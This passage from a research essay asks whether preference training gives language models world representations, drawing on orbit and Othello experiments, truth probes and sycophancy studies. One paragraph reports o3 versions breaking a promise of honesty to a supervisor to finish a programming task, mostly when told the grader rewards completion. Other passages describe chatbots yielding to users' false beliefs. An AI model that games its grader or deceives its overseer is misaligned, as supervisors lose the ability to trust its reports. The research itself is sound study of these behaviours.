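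In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues went on to test how a network learns something new. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a 109-million-parameter network to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it hadn't seen.

According to Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

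$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the network had learned to predict orbits by tracking masses and distances, a little extra training should have been enough for it to predict forces. The researchers gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

The researchers then trained the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The software found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the software recovered Newton's law every time.

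Researchers also trained networks on Othello and then on small new tasks in which the correct output depended only on the board. The networks didn't reliably treat games that led to the same board alike. They also tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. This is consistent with the finding that Othello-GPT uses an internal board to choose moves, because a network can use a representation for the task it learned and not rely on it when it learns another.

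A model trained on approval might make the equivalent mistake and treat things alike because its evaluators judge them alike. The misinformed copy would then group waxy red herbs with ordinary red ones. Researchers could test this by teaching each copy a new fact that depends on whether a herb works, such as that working herbs cost more. They would leave waxy red herbs out of the examples and then ask each copy to price them. An informed copy that grouped herbs by whether they work should give waxy red herbs a low price.

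A failure on this test would be harder to interpret than a success. The orbit network had learned only to predict positions, and further training may have overwritten useful states before the network could apply them to forces. It might have learned the new task differently with more examples or smaller adjustments.

### A network that learns only from preferences

The herb experiment starts from a base model, which already has concepts such as sap, leaves and bleeding. Even if the model learned the rule from its evaluators, it would have built the rule from representations it already had. Only an experiment on a network without predictive pre-training could show that training on preferences is enough to create a world representation from scratch.

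Othello would be a convenient test, because researchers already know how to find and edit a network's internal representation of the board. They could train a network from random parameters by having it propose two moves in each position. A program with access to the board would choose between them, preferring a legal move to an illegal one. The network would receive only the list of moves so far and would never be trained to predict recorded games.

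A model learning Othello from preferences between pairs of moves would receive some useful feedback from the start. If each move independently has a 7% chance of being legal, as for the untrained copy of Othello-GPT, about 13% of pairs contain exactly one legal move. But learning would be slow, and the program labeling the pairs might have to make a billion comparisons or more to match Othello-GPT's 20 million games of up to 60 moves each. People couldn't supply that many, and success would show what preferences can teach in principle but not what they teach in ordinary chatbot training.

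After training, the researchers would use probes to look for a representation of the board in the network, then edit it to see whether the network's moves change. If the two-source view is right, they would find no representation, or a much worse one than training on prediction produces. If the network did represent the board and use it, training on preferences must have created the representation.

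When the evaluator sees the board correctly, the true board and the believed board are the same, so researchers could separate them by using evaluators who make mistakes. A disc in Othello can trap others in eight directions, so each of eight evaluators could ignore a different direction. As a game went on, the evaluators would disagree more and more about which discs had changed colour, and the true board would often differ from all eight believed boards.

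The researchers would then probe the network for nine boards, the true one and each evaluator's. If the network used the true board, it would be representing something that no evaluator believed, which would be strong evidence against the approval-only view. The network might instead combine the evaluators' boards by majority vote, so the researchers would have to look at squares where the majority is wrong. On those squares, the true board earns less approval than the majority's board, so a network would represent the true board only if the full rules of Othello were easier to learn than eight mistaken versions and a vote.

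How much of the board the network represents may also depend on whether the evaluators compare single moves or whole games. Othello networks represent parts of the board that don't affect the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes this partly to "pre-caching", in which a network computes something early because it will be useful later. Training on preferences between whole games might encourage more pre-caching.

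*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, the closest existing work, tests whether a better representation of a cube puzzle helps later reinforcement learning. It keeps pre-training, whereas the Othello experiment would remove it to test whether training on preferences can produce a representation at all.

### Changing the evaluator

Researchers can also study a finished chatbot by changing what they tell it about who will judge its answers. Suppose a prompt asks how to treat a nosebleed and says that the reader is either a nurse who checks everything in a manual or a parent who learned to tilt the head back. The researchers would record the chatbot's advice and apply a truth probe to the statement that leaning forward is correct. If the advice changed but the probe's reading didn't, the chatbot would have adapted to its reader while still representing the fact internally.

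Shapira and colleagues tested chatbots' answers but not their internal readings. They gave four recent chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions, along with a user's wrong answer. They told the chatbot either that the user would see its reply or that only an independent grader would. The wrong answer influenced the chatbots by a similar amount in both conditions, which is evidence against the idea that they agreed in order to please the user.

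However, both prompts also said that the chatbot's score depended only on being correct, so flattering the user would not have raised it. The result might be different if the prompt said the user would do the scoring.

Shapira and colleagues also found that chatbots often accept a false claim from someone other than the user, and more often when the source seems reliable. This is a problem for any experiment whose prompts describe an evaluator's opinions, because the chatbot may treat those opinions as evidence. If a prompt says that a doctor recommends tilting the head back, both the advice and the truth reading could change because the chatbot has become less sure of the fact. A better prompt would describe an evaluator whose opinion is not evidence about the fact, such as a parent who has confused two leaflets.

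Another problem is that a chatbot may agree with a user simply because it makes the same mistake. To address this, Ying and colleagues first ask each question without any context. They then add a user's biography and preferred answer, and look for cases where the chatbot changes its answer to match. They compare these with cases where the question and biography are the same but the preferred answer is different, and the chatbot keeps its original answer. The biographies claim expertise, though, so some of the changes may also be a response to evidence.

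Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed models' information about evaluators by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while in the other these preferences are swapped. The researchers did not put this information in the prompt because they worried that a model would disbelieve an odd description of its grader or recognize it as a test.

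They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. In the test, a model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, and could finish a programming task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

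This is good evidence that training can make a model use information about its evaluator. It doesn't show that the model lacks or ignores information about the task, since a model has to understand a programming problem to satisfy any grader. The training also used mostly automated graders rather than people choosing between two chat replies, so it may not reflect ordinary preference training.

Combining these methods would give a better test. Researchers could use documents to teach one copy of a chatbot that its evaluators favour the folk remedy for nosebleeds, and another copy that its evaluators check answers against a manual. The researchers would then compare the copies' advice and truth readings with those of the base model. The documents would have to say clearly that the folk remedy is wrong, or a copy might learn that the remedy works.

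### Altering truth and approval separately

The previous design changes the information a model receives about its evaluator. A more direct test changes the corresponding internal state and measures the effect on the output. Researchers need one direction in the model's activations that tracks whether a statement is true and another that tracks whether the evaluator believes it.

Researchers could find separate directions in a model's activations for truth and for the evaluator's belief, using prompts with true and false statements, some of which the evaluator believes and some of which the evaluator doesn't. Subtracting the average activations for false statements from those for true ones gives the truth direction, as in earlier work. The same subtraction for statements the evaluator does and doesn't believe gives the belief direction. The evaluator believes the same share of true statements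 as false ones, so neither direction should contain much of the other.

The researchers would move each direction by the same amount in the base model and again after preference training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the base model moving the truth direction changes the advice on nosebleeds in 40 of 100 cases and moving the evaluator direction changes it in 20. If those counts became 20 and 60 after training, the chatbot would have started to rely more on what evaluators believe, as the approval-only view predicts. If they became 70 and 20, it would have started to rely more on truth. The two-source view allows either change, but implies that both directions already existed in the base model.

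Most existing experiments alter a direction for giving in to a user, rather than a direction for what the user believes. Genadi and colleagues could change a model's accuracy and its tendency to give in separately. Vennemeyer and colleagues separated the direction for agreeing with false claims from the direction for agreeing with true ones. When they repeated the test in longer conversations where a user kept pressing a false belief, the first direction affected how soon the model gave in 13 times as much as the second.

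When Shapira and colleagues removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy, the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. An edit meant to stop a chatbot from pleasing its evaluator could therefore also stop it from learning from that evaluator, so researchers would have to check that the evaluator direction doesn't affect how the model responds to evidence in general.

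Edits can also change answers for reasons unrelated to what the experiment is testing. Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the options to check whether their edits made a model less sycophantic or only less likely to choose the option labelled "Agree". They also repeated the edits with random directions of the same size. Experiments on this question would need both checks.

Some models may not have a suitable direction to alter. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) looks for one that tracks giving in under pressure, and argues that researchers should check that they can read a behaviour from a direction before they try to control the behaviour with it. If they can't, a failed edit is no evidence about what the model represents.

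### What no experiment would settle

Even perfect results would leave room for disagreement about what a model's internal state represents. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that labels meant to mark truth may fit "being widely believed by experts" nearly as well. Experiments can reduce this problem by including cases where experts are wrong, as the misinformed copy does, but only when the experimenters know about the error.

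Friedman and Duede also doubt that probes can distinguish a belief from what philosophers call acceptance. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent and plan the defence accordingly without believing it. Either state could guide a model's answers and show up in a probe. Friedman and Duede recommend observing how a model behaves when the evidence or the practical stakes change, since beliefs should respond mainly to evidence. The trial reports in the herb experiment provide such a test.

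The disagreement about history, by contrast, doesn't depend on a missing measurement. Suppose the informed copy gives good advice, makes good forecasts, changes its advice when a herb fails and uses the same internal state throughout. Someone who thinks that content depends on current use could conclude that the state is about herbs. But if content depends on what training selected, we still need to know why the state was rewarded, and we can't learn that from the rewards if the handbook's readers were right about every herb.

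They would also disagree about a network that got the same parameters by luck, even if they knew everything about both networks, including how each came about.
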